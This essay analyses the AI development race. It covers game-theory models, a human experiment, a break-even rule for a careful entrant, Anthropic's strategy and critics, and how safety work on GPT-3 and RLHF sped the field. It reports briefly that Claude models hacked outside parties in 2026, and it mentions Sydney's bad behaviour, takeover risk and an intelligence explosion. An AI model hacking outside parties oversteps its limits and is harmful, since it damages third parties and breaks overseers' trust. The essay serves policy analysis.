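In an assurance game, a developer does best to hold back if its rival will, and to race only if its rival will race. It is stable for both to hold back or for both to race, and which one happens depends on what each expects of the other. A careful developer that shows convincingly that it will hold back therefore gives its rival a reason to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, showing this only makes it easier for the rival to win.

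Which game the AI race resembles depends on what the competitors want and how likely they think a disaster is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma because it assumes that each cares more about being ahead of the other than about safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the same payoffs to people who favour racing, but argues that these people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two states choosing between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Their choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology and how uncertain they are about it.

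*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a disaster, however large, would not deter every competitor, because a disaster that hits them all equally cancels out when each compares winning with losing. That is correct if your rival will run the same risk whatever you do. But if holding back makes a disaster less likely, the danger doesn't cancel out, and fear of it can restrain even a selfish competitor.

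Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when this happens. Writing after Amodei's September 2026 call to pace the frontier, they ask whether two profit-seeking firms would do so without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible only once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

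If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is very low, both earn more by racing than by both keeping to a safe pace, so they face no dilemma. The public may still prefer the safe pace, since the firms count only their own lost profits. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both stable, as in an assurance game. At high levels, it is no longer stable for both firms always to race, but pacing remains stable. The leader moves ahead of safety knowledge by a distance it chooses, then pauses until either that knowledge or its rival catches up. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, though in the main example even very fast progress leaves some levels of danger at which racing is stable.

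In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes mutual restraint harder because a firm could build a large lead before its rival noticed and responded. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safer when they knew less about each other's capabilities, but in their model each team chooses once and cannot react to what it learns. Firms that watch each other for years are closer to those in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A developer that withholds a powerful AI model for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026, may therefore make mutual restraint harder unless it tells its rivals what the AI model can do. Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms, so their results do not show how a third would affect mutual restraint.

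### An experiment with human players

The models assume that competitors calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online to play an AI race game, and 340 finished. The game belongs to the same line of research as an influential 2020 model by Han and colleagues, in which developers follow simple strategies such as always playing safe.

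Participants played in pairs, each representing a company in a technology race. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who went further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

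The payoffs show how the level of risk can change the kind of game people are playing. If players could choose only between always Safe and always Unsafe, their expected earnings in units would be:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
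| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the opponent does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60 and 90 per cent, the payoffs form an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. They form a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 per cent, a range the experiment did not include.

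Players could change their choice each round, which makes constant safety hard to sustain. A player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who is always Safe finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that player faces a 10 per cent chance of a setback but earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

Participants chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of decisions after the first round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and in 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, but found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The 10 per cent group, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. They had also predicted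 that people's attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant link.

The researchers emphasise findings from analyses they had not planned beforehand. The clearest is that participants tended to follow their rival. In a regression without interaction terms, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The planned analysis allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. In that analysis, among participants who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

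The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. The claim may well be true, but this experiment doesn't establish it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one regression, which was just significant, and by about a fifth in another, which was not significant. In the two simpler regressions that included race position, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices, but neither result was significant at the usual level.

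The original experiment also cannot show the effect of adding a competitor, or even of competition itself, because every participant had exactly one rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models, whose choices are poor evidence of how managers behave. The people in the original experiment played for a £2 prize, had two minutes for each decision and did not answer to a board, customers or a regulator. A setback in the game hurt only the player who caused it, while a serious AI accident could hurt everyone, including a developer that had deliberately stayed behind.

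The tendency to follow a rival is the finding most likely to carry over to firms, since people behave similarly in other repeated games of cooperation. Even then, the experiment is at most evidence of the direction of the effect, not its size. A company can see its rivals' releases more easily than their precautions, so it may not know whether they are being careless.

### The assumptions that matter most

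Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins everything and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the AI race so far, however, several companies sell competitive models at the same time. Developers have less reason to cut corners if coming second is bearable, but losers that also finish their systems can each cause a disaster. Suppose that teams made the same choices as before and that their failures were independent. The chance of at least one disaster would be 75 per cent with two teams at a safety level of 0.5, and 96 per cent with three teams at 0.33. A third team that took full precautions would add nothing to the danger, but it would not prevent the others' disasters.

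The models also assume that safety slows a team down. In the 2013 paper, each unit of safety takes one unit off a team's score. If it took off only two-thirds of a unit, three teams would choose the same safety level, 0.5, that two teams choose when it takes off a full unit. A newcomer whose research reduced the penalty that much for every team could therefore offset the effect of its joining the race, provided that its rivals used the research to be safer and did not respond by building something more dangerous. Some precautions may not slow a developer at all, because they make a product more reliable and customers will pay for that. Developers would take those even in a race, so the models apply only to the other precautions, such as delaying a release for more testing.

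Advocates of building first most directly reject the assumption that teams are equal, because they believe they are more careful. But in the model, the more careful of two equally capable teams usually loses. With μ at 0.5, a team that sets its safety 0.1 higher than its only rival's wins 32 per cent of the time, and one that sets it 0.2 higher wins 18 per cent. To have an even chance with an extra 0.1 of safety, a team would need to be 0.1 more capable on average, and it would need a larger lead before its care made much difference to the outcome. The teams in the model also agree about how dangerous the technology is. If they disagreed, the team that most underrated the danger would cut its precautions furthest, much as in the unilateralist's curse, and would also be the most likely to finish first, since the highest score wins.

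## When would a careful developer at the front lower the total risk?

In the simplest race models, a careful team matters only if it wins or if it changes how hard its rivals push, but Anthropic claims a wider influence. Amodei writes that it was founded on the theory that it could make AI less risky across the whole industry. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

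A careful company at the front could lower the total risk in four ways. It could finish first in place of a careless one. It could do safety research that requires the most capable models. It could improve its rivals' behaviour and the laws that bind them. It could also gain a lead and use the extra time to work on safety. The company doesn't need to achieve all four, but the benefits it does achieve must outweigh the danger it adds by making everyone hurry.

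### Taking the place of a less careful winner

A careful developer reduces the danger by winning if it is safer than the company that would otherwise have won, even if it is not safe itself. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong by CA23 (2026), calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that its models are less "prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's, meaning that they have fewer of the ordinary faults of present-day systems. This is weak evidence about much more capable systems, because a developer can train away a fault only if it can recognise it. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023 using the example of chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's.

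The benefit also depends on which company the newcomer beats, and the newcomer cannot choose this. Finishing ahead of a reckless developer may remove a lot of risk, but finishing ahead of one nearly as careful as the newcomer removes very little.

Winning the race may not remove the danger either, because the losing companies would still have their researchers and computers, and any of them could build a dangerous system a few months later. Amodei replies that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. As an example, he says that Anthropic held Mythos back from general release for months, which allowed many companies to secure their systems before models with similar hacking abilities became widely available. If he is right, being first gave protection against one kind of attack, but nobody knows whether the same approach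 would work against a careless developer's superintelligence.

CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company's strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to work on safety, and then complete an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. It would then gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that removes the danger from everyone else's AI. Whether or not this inference is right, a careful developer that wins the race needs some way to protect the world from its rivals' AI, or it will only have delayed the danger.

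### Research that needs frontier models

In *Core Views*, Anthropic defended working on frontier models by arguing that researchers rarely make fast progress without close contact with the thing they study, and that those who work from theory alone may solve problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. It thought that large models differed in kind from small ones, so studying small models would not be enough. It concluded that too much caution could do harm, because vital research would slow dramatically if the most safety-conscious researchers only ever worked with systems far behind the frontier. It also wanted an organisation with experience of putting new safety findings into real systems quickly.

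How much this research could achieve depends on how hard the safety problem is, which Anthropic said it did not know. It described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever Anthropic does, so its choices matter less. In the intermediate one, safety is difficult but possible, and Anthropic's main contribution is to find and spread safe training methods. In the pessimistic one, no method works, and Anthropic's job is to gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions, so that they can prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

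The case for a careful developer is strongest in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, the company would have to recognise its situation and then argue against its own business. Anthropic warned that the signs of it could be sudden and hard to spot, and said it should act as though it might be in that scenario until it had good evidence otherwise. Amodei now says he believes safe AI is possible, and says Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind about that. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or why he expects to notice in time if he is wrong.

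In his notes, *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, the software designer Andy Matuschak objects that Anthropic's document never discusses incentives. He writes that the founders, investors and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that any claim that they will resist it needs a long justification. This pressure is a particular problem in the pessimistic scenario, because the company would have the most to lose just when it most needed to stop.

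*My understanding of Anthropic strategy* partly answers the worry that the research might be useless. If large language models don't lead to artificial general intelligence, research on them will be less useful, but Anthropic's part in the race will also have done less harm, because faster progress on those models won't have brought dangerous systems closer. This answer doesn't apply if language models do lead to dangerous systems and the research doesn't make them safe, which is the outcome that worries critics most.

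A developer close behind the leader could also do this research. Outside researchers could even do some of it at other companies, if those companies gave them enough access. But they would find it harder to change how those companies train their models, which is the best argument for careful researchers having their own company.

### Does good practice spread?

Matuschak also asked why other laboratories would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top". He expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and to match practices that attract talented people. He also thinks detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the industry.

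Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says that many came because of some responsible practice. When one accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He writes that those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, but Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so others can't check how often it works. Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values, which would give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits.

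The best-known practice that has spread is publishing a policy that ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. After Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed their own frameworks. California then wrote the idea into law in SB 53, and New York did so in the RAISE Act. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic counts this as a success, and he doesn't dispute it.

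The two state laws came after the first frameworks, so they cannot have caused them. But a company that expects regulation has a reason to write its own rules first, and governments were already asking for frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish them. Anthropic's example probably influenced what the documents looked like, while political pressure may explain why so many companies wrote one. The frameworks also did not produce agreement about how dangerous any particular model was. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, citing competition.

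A more recent test is the adoption of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. This fits the race to the top well, because OpenAI matched a specific promise that no law required. The White House accord signed later that month also encouraged companies to take similar steps, so any company that adopts embedded evaluators from now on may be responding to the government.

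Incidents could explain some of the change too. In 2026 Claude models hacked outside parties. Anthropic at first told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the cause was best understood as a misconfiguration. Any developer could see that its own models might do something similar, and that inviting inspectors in would reassure the public. Companies can also decide to act because of an incident and then copy what a rival has done.

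The promise has also weakened in practice. Mowshowitz finds that the laboratories are letting evaluators in but not giving them an employee's full access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes OpenAI as allowing "at least some form of" embedded evaluators. A rival can adopt a practice in name much more easily than in substance, so it is easy to overestimate how far good practice has spread.

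Some of Anthropic's more expensive practices have not spread. In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei listed what the company had given up for safety. Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block a good deal of legitimate research, and he says that competitors win customers by advertising more permissive models. He also says that Anthropic was the first frontier company to stop selling to businesses controlled from China, and believes that it is still the only one. These examples show that Anthropic makes real sacrifices, as Amodei intended, but they also show that its rivals have declined to make the same ones.

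These cases suggest that companies copy cheap practices more readily than expensive ones, but there are too few cases to prove it, and Amodei picked his for their cost. Even so, CA23 concedes that Anthropic has probably led some competitors to adopt better safety practices than they otherwise would have. This carries more weight than Anthropic's own claim because it comes from a critic, though it doesn't indicate how large the improvement was.

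### Influence on the law

A successful AI company can also influence legislation, and CA23 accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for this. Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in passing SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and that it argued for a stronger law than California adopted. If he is right, Anthropic helped put some limits on every frontier developer, including those that would never have copied it voluntarily.

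Influence can also weaken the law. In September 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices and that would have overridden a significant part of state law on AI safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz doubts that the bill would have been better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company supports overriding state law only narrowly and in return for a very strong federal standard, and he promised to revise the text. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz answers that the draft contained no such standard. In November Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Anthropic had moved towards its critics, but only after a leak let them object. Legislators who trust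 a company because of its reputation for safety may also examine its proposals less closely.

### Does it work from second place?

In his October reply, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. He later conceded that they also work when it is behind. These statements can both be true if a company loses only a little influence by being second but a lot by falling well behind. A careful developer could then keep most of its influence while letting someone else push the frontier forward.

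The spread of scaling policies suggests that a developer can influence others without being first. When Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, most people regarded OpenAI's GPT-4 as the best model available, yet OpenAI produced its own framework within months. Recruitment doesn't depend on being first either. To attract talented people, a company usually needs good models and enough computing power, but candidates do join companies that are in second place.

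Some benefits depend on being ahead. Anthropic could give companies time to repair their software by holding Mythos back only because no rival had released an equally capable model. A company in second place could have offered the same help, but it could not have delayed the threat. Being first rather than a close second therefore helps mainly by letting a developer control when a capability reaches the public, and less by letting it set an example.

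### A break-even rule

A simple rule shows how these benefits compare with the harm of adding a competitor. Let r be the chance of a catastrophe if a rival wins, and s the chance if the careful developer wins. Let q be the chance that the careful developer finishes first. Suppose that its example, research and lobbying reduce the danger from a winning rival by i. Finally, let d be the danger that its entry adds for everyone through haste. Entry lowers the total risk if:

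q(r − s) + (1 − q)i > d

If the careful developer stays out, the risk is r. If it enters, the risk is s when it wins and r − i when a rival wins, so the average risk is qs + (1 − q)(r − i) before counting the effect of haste. The left-hand side of the rule is the difference between r and this average.

Suppose the risk is 30 per cent if a rival wins and 15 per cent if the careful developer wins. Suppose also that the careful developer has a one-in-four chance of winning, and that its influence lowers the risk if a rival wins by 2 percentage points. Its chance of winning would then reduce the total risk by 3.75 points (a quarter of 15), and its influence would reduce it by another 1.5 (three-quarters of 2). Entering the race would lower the total risk only if the haste it causes adds less than 5.25 points.

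| Chance that the careful developer wins | Benefit from winning | Benefit from influence | Most haste it can add and still break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 points | 1.9 points | 2.65 points |
| 10% | 1.5 points | 1.8 points | 3.3 points |
| 25% | 3.75 points | 1.5 points | 5.25 points |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 1 point | 8.5 points |
| 75% | 11.25 points | 0.5 points | 11.75 points |

With these figures, winning matters more than influence once a company's chance of winning exceeds about 12 per cent. A company that is unlikely to win relies mainly on its influence to lower the risk, so it can justify very little haste unless its example strongly affects what others do.

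The inputs also affect one another. A company raises its chance of winning by moving faster, but this makes its rivals hurry. In the table, going from a 25 to a 50 per cent chance raises the break-even point by 3.25 points. If the extra speed adds more haste than that, trying harder to win increases the total risk, even if the world is still safer than it would have been without the company. A careful developer can therefore be right to enter a race without trying to lead it.

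Amodei calls this conflict "a real tension". He says the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. In the rule, leading increases both i and d. If leading raised the benefit to rivals from 2 points to 4, the break-even point at a 50 per cent chance of winning would be 9.5, so the company could add slightly more haste without raising the total risk. Amodei says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing the two over six years, but that its record supports the strategy overall. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is running both races at once and encouraging its rivals to do the same. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the safety practices at the "top" are inadequate.

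Competition can hurry even companies that have no interest in catastrophic risk. One contributor to the discussion *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* points out that any company has ordinary reasons to delay a release, such as security flaws and bugs, but becomes more willing to release despite them when it faces more competition. The same contributor guesses that Anthropic's presence now speeds up its rivals "at least a little", but not by much, and thinks that its founding had a larger effect.

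The difficulty of the safety problem may matter more than any company's position. Suppose nobody knows how to control very capable systems, so the risk is 90 per cent if a rival wins and 88 per cent if the careful developer does. With a one-in-four chance of winning and a 1-point benefit to rivals, the break-even point falls to 1.25 points. Entry also achieves little if AI turns out to be safe in almost anyone's hands, because the original risk is small. Under this rule, the case for entry is strongest in Anthropic's intermediate scenario, where care makes a large difference to the outcome.

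Nobody has measured any of these inputs, so a supporter and a critic of Anthropic can each choose plausible figures that favor their view. The rule also compares only entering the race with staying out of it, so a company that passes might still have had a better option. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he isn't confident whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

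### How long are the leads?

A company can use up its lead, unlike most of the other benefits of being careful and ahead. Anthropic used part of a several-month lead when it held Mythos back.

By November the gap looked much smaller. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Ten days later Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Fable 5.2 therefore led Astra on that index for at most ten days. Astra was three points behind on another index, from the company Artificial Analysis.

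Release dates are an imperfect measure, because companies keep finished models to themselves for different lengths of time. Models with equal scores can also differ. Mowshowitz, for example, later judged that Astra was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways. Still, a company that wants to pause needs to be ahead of its rivals' internal models, which it usually cannot see. It may believe it has months to spare when a rival is about to catch up.

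CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead when it reaches the most capable AI that it can control. The Mythos episode doesn't refute this prediction, which is about a later moment, but it does show why a company might lack a lead when it needs one most. Anthropic gave up part of its advantage to deal with the danger of hacking. A company that does this for each new danger has to regain its lead each time by moving faster than its rivals, which may make them hurry again.

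### What could a short lead buy?

A developer can do some useful work in a few weeks or months. Anthropic used the four months between February and June to strengthen its safeguards against hacking, while its partners repaired their systems. During a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, it plans to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A developer could also repeat a worrying test, fix a known fault or warn a government in a month.

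A month is probably too short to solve a research problem that has been open for years. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* describes a disagreement with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, about whether making superintelligence safe would require a pause of ten years or more. The essay puts the chance at 15 per cent, and Hatfield-Dodds puts it at about 5. Both sides thought the answer mattered a great deal to whether Anthropic's approach made sense. If the work does take ten years, a one-month lead would provide less than 1 per cent of the time needed. Even a much shorter project could take a year or two, and no American company has claimed a lead that long.

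A developer also has to know when to use its lead to pause. If it pauses too early, it may study a system that doesn't yet have the dangerous properties. If it waits too long, it may already have lost control or been overtaken. Anthropic has warned that the signs of a pessimistic scenario could be sudden and hard to spot, which would make this choice harder.

Pausing helps more if rivals can see it, because they may then slow down too. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm its delay, since both the original date and the new one come only from the company. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's October prospectus had already told investors that a training run was delayed by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But rivals cannot see how much work continued during the delay. In Fudenberg and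 Koh's model, this kind of secrecy makes mutual restraint harder.

### Could recursive self-improvement lengthen a lead?

If AI systems do much of the research, a short lead could contain a lot more work. Suppose two laboratories both do research ten times as fast as people could without AI, and one is a month ahead. If the leader stops improving its models and turns its AI systems to safety, it could use that month to do safety research that would take people ten months without AI. The effect seems smaller for now. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so each month contained about two months of progress at the earlier pace.

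The rival would still be only a month behind in calendar time. People would have that month to check the results, decide whether to trust them and persuade a government to act, and AI cannot speed up all of those steps as much as it speeds up research. The lead would grow beyond a month only if being ahead helped the leader advance faster than the rival, for example because its better models discovered improvements that the rival's could not. Even then, the rival could close the gap by stealing the model or learning the method.

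Faster research also helps only if AI is good at safety work. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #194* noted a finding that GPT-6 Astra performs worse than expected on safety research tasks. If this is true of AI systems generally, automating research will widen the gap between what models can do and what people know about controlling them. Anthropic argued in *Core Views* that AI systems would eventually have to help supervise themselves, because people alone could not provide enough high-quality supervision. A developer that used its lead this way would also have to trust the systems whose safety it was trying to establish.

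There may be little time to build such a lead. After METR's report on the acceleration of AI research, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "material risk" of an AI takeover within the next six to twelve months. Mowshowitz agrees that the danger is substantial but thinks many people changed their forecasts too much.

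If a lead could keep growing, the leader would also give up more by pausing, and its rivals would have more reason to rush before the gap became permanent. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun's claim that the company will spend money from its stock market listing on computing power to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals. Amodei, by contrast, wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Without limits that also bind its rivals, any slowdown would reduce Anthropic's lead, which by CA23's estimate would be gone in less than a month.

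## Have safety-focused laboratories sped AI up?

A careful developer lowers the total risk only if the good it does outweighs the harm from the haste it causes. By the early 2020s, people in AI safety called the danger of causing haste "acceleration risk". The journalist Karen Hao describes it in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, as the risk of setting off a competition between companies or countries that makes AI advance dangerously fast. She adds that much of the work behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects, including code generation, learning from human feedback and research on how models improve as they grow.

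### How one laboratory can speed up others

A laboratory can show that a method works, by publishing it or by visibly succeeding with it. It can release a product that attracts money and rivals. It can build a better model than anyone else's, which pressures competitors to match it. It can train people who later found or join competitors. Other developers can train their own models on its models' outputs, which is called distillation.

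A company can decide not to publish or release something, but it can't stop its staff from leaving with what they know. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in October 2019. According to Hao, he brought with him a memo in favor of larger language models and soon circulated it there. In the years that followed, people on online AI safety forums encouraged readers to take jobs at the major laboratories, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, to influence them from inside. That advice was based on the assumption that the recruits would change the laboratories more than they sped them up.

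Zarkesh, the former Anthropic employee, thinks the company accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, by helping Chinese developers through distillation, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He gives no figures. Distillation mainly helps followers, since a model trained on Claude's answers can approach Claude's abilities but is unlikely to go far beyond them. It directly shortens the leader's lead, which may then make the leader hurry. Chinese developers could also have used other companies' models, so Anthropic is responsible for only part of whatever they gained.

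### The scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's large language models grew partly out of a safety project. In 2017, a team at OpenAI led by Dario Amodei began to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. OpenAI's first large language model, Alec Radford's GPT-1, was too weak for this. Radford therefore worked with Amodei's safety researchers on GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

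Amodei's researchers also worked out "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of data it learns from and the computing power used to train it. They published these in January 2020, and four of the paper's authors later helped to found Anthropic. A company can use a scaling law to estimate how good a large model will be before paying for it, so publishing one makes a huge investment less risky for every company.

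Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. This was a version of the build-it-first argument, in which OpenAI would gain a lead and use it to make the models safe. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them on one model, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues argued for growing more gradually. The resulting model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

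The plan required OpenAI to keep its methods and models to itself, but OpenAI didn't. It held back the full GPT-2 for about nine months, but published enough about the method for Connor Leahy, who later co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, to train his own version. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3. Amodei and others had helped create OpenAI's lead but did not control how the company used it. They complained to board members that Altman had already decided to offer access while letting people who disagreed believe they had a say.

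There is good evidence that this work sped up the field. In April 2019, OpenAI researchers showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2. Hao writes that this softened his opposition just enough for Microsoft to invest $1 billion, which gave OpenAI the computers for GPT-3. After GPT-3 came out, DeepMind put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta asked their leaders to do the same.

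However, some of the ingredients came from researchers who were not working on safety. A Google team had invented the Transformer, the network design behind all these models, and Radford had built GPT-1 without any safety purpose. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that the technology is "built from simple components" and that anyone with enough money can build it.

But in 2020 few people with enough money wanted to build a model like GPT-3. Hao found that the leaders of Google and Meta turned down their own researchers, and that neither those companies nor Chinese ones committed fully to scaling until after ChatGPT. She concludes that only OpenAI, with its billionaire founders, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money, would have done it at the time. Her reporting is strong evidence that nobody else was about to build GPT-3, but it can't show how long others would have waited. Computing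 power was getting cheaper, so each year the same experiment would have needed a less committed backer. GPT-3 is probably the case in which safety-minded researchers advanced the frontier most, but there is no good estimate of how far.

### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published an early version in 2017. Their systems learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots while people judged less than 1 per cent of the systems' behaviour, which showed that human feedback could be affordable.

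Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in early 2023. He had expected simple versions of RLHF to fail on very capable systems, because people can't always judge the consequences of an AI system's actions. But many researchers thought even the simple version was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail or how to fix it. He wanted to get it working so that they would be. Irving then led a larger team that applied RLHF to language models and completed its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left, and they improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products.

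Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano's essay appeared, replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. He added that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own version of RLHF except Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of the same people worked there. He said he had warned for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models.

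Christiano thought RLHF mattered much less. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained to imitate highly rated answers and another trained with RLHF, and comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He believed training on good examples of dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

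A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, seemed to offer a test. People made informed guesses that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable". Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. For example, Sydney often repeated itself, which earlier models trained without RLHF had not done. One contributor suggested that RLHF does more to prevent terrible answers than to improve good ones. If so, tests of average quality would understate RLHF's commercial value, because a large company worries most about answers that attract bad press.

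Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have chosen other work if someone had persuaded him of the danger. The people most likely to replace a safety researcher may be safety researchers too, who would respond to the same arguments.

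Christiano also admitted that he had wrongly expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working on the smaller GPT-3 models. He was off by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could therefore have worked on other things and waited for someone to develop RLHF anyway. He thought there was a stronger case that safety-minded people had done harm by helping to train language models at all. On this view, scaling up GPT-3 was a more serious mistake than developing RLHF, if either was a mistake.

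### Claude held back, ChatGPT hurried out

By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a chatbot far more capable than anything Amodei had seen. TIME reported that he decided not to release it, partly to avoid triggering a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. In 2024 Amodei said he suspected he had made the right decision, but that the question was "not totally clear-cut".

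Two press reports suggest that fear of a rival hastened ChatGPT's release. Kevin Roose reported in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (2023) that in mid-November 2022 an OpenAI executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. Some employees were confused, because the company had spent the year working towards GPT-4. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, summarised the reason as not wanting to be upstaged by other companies.

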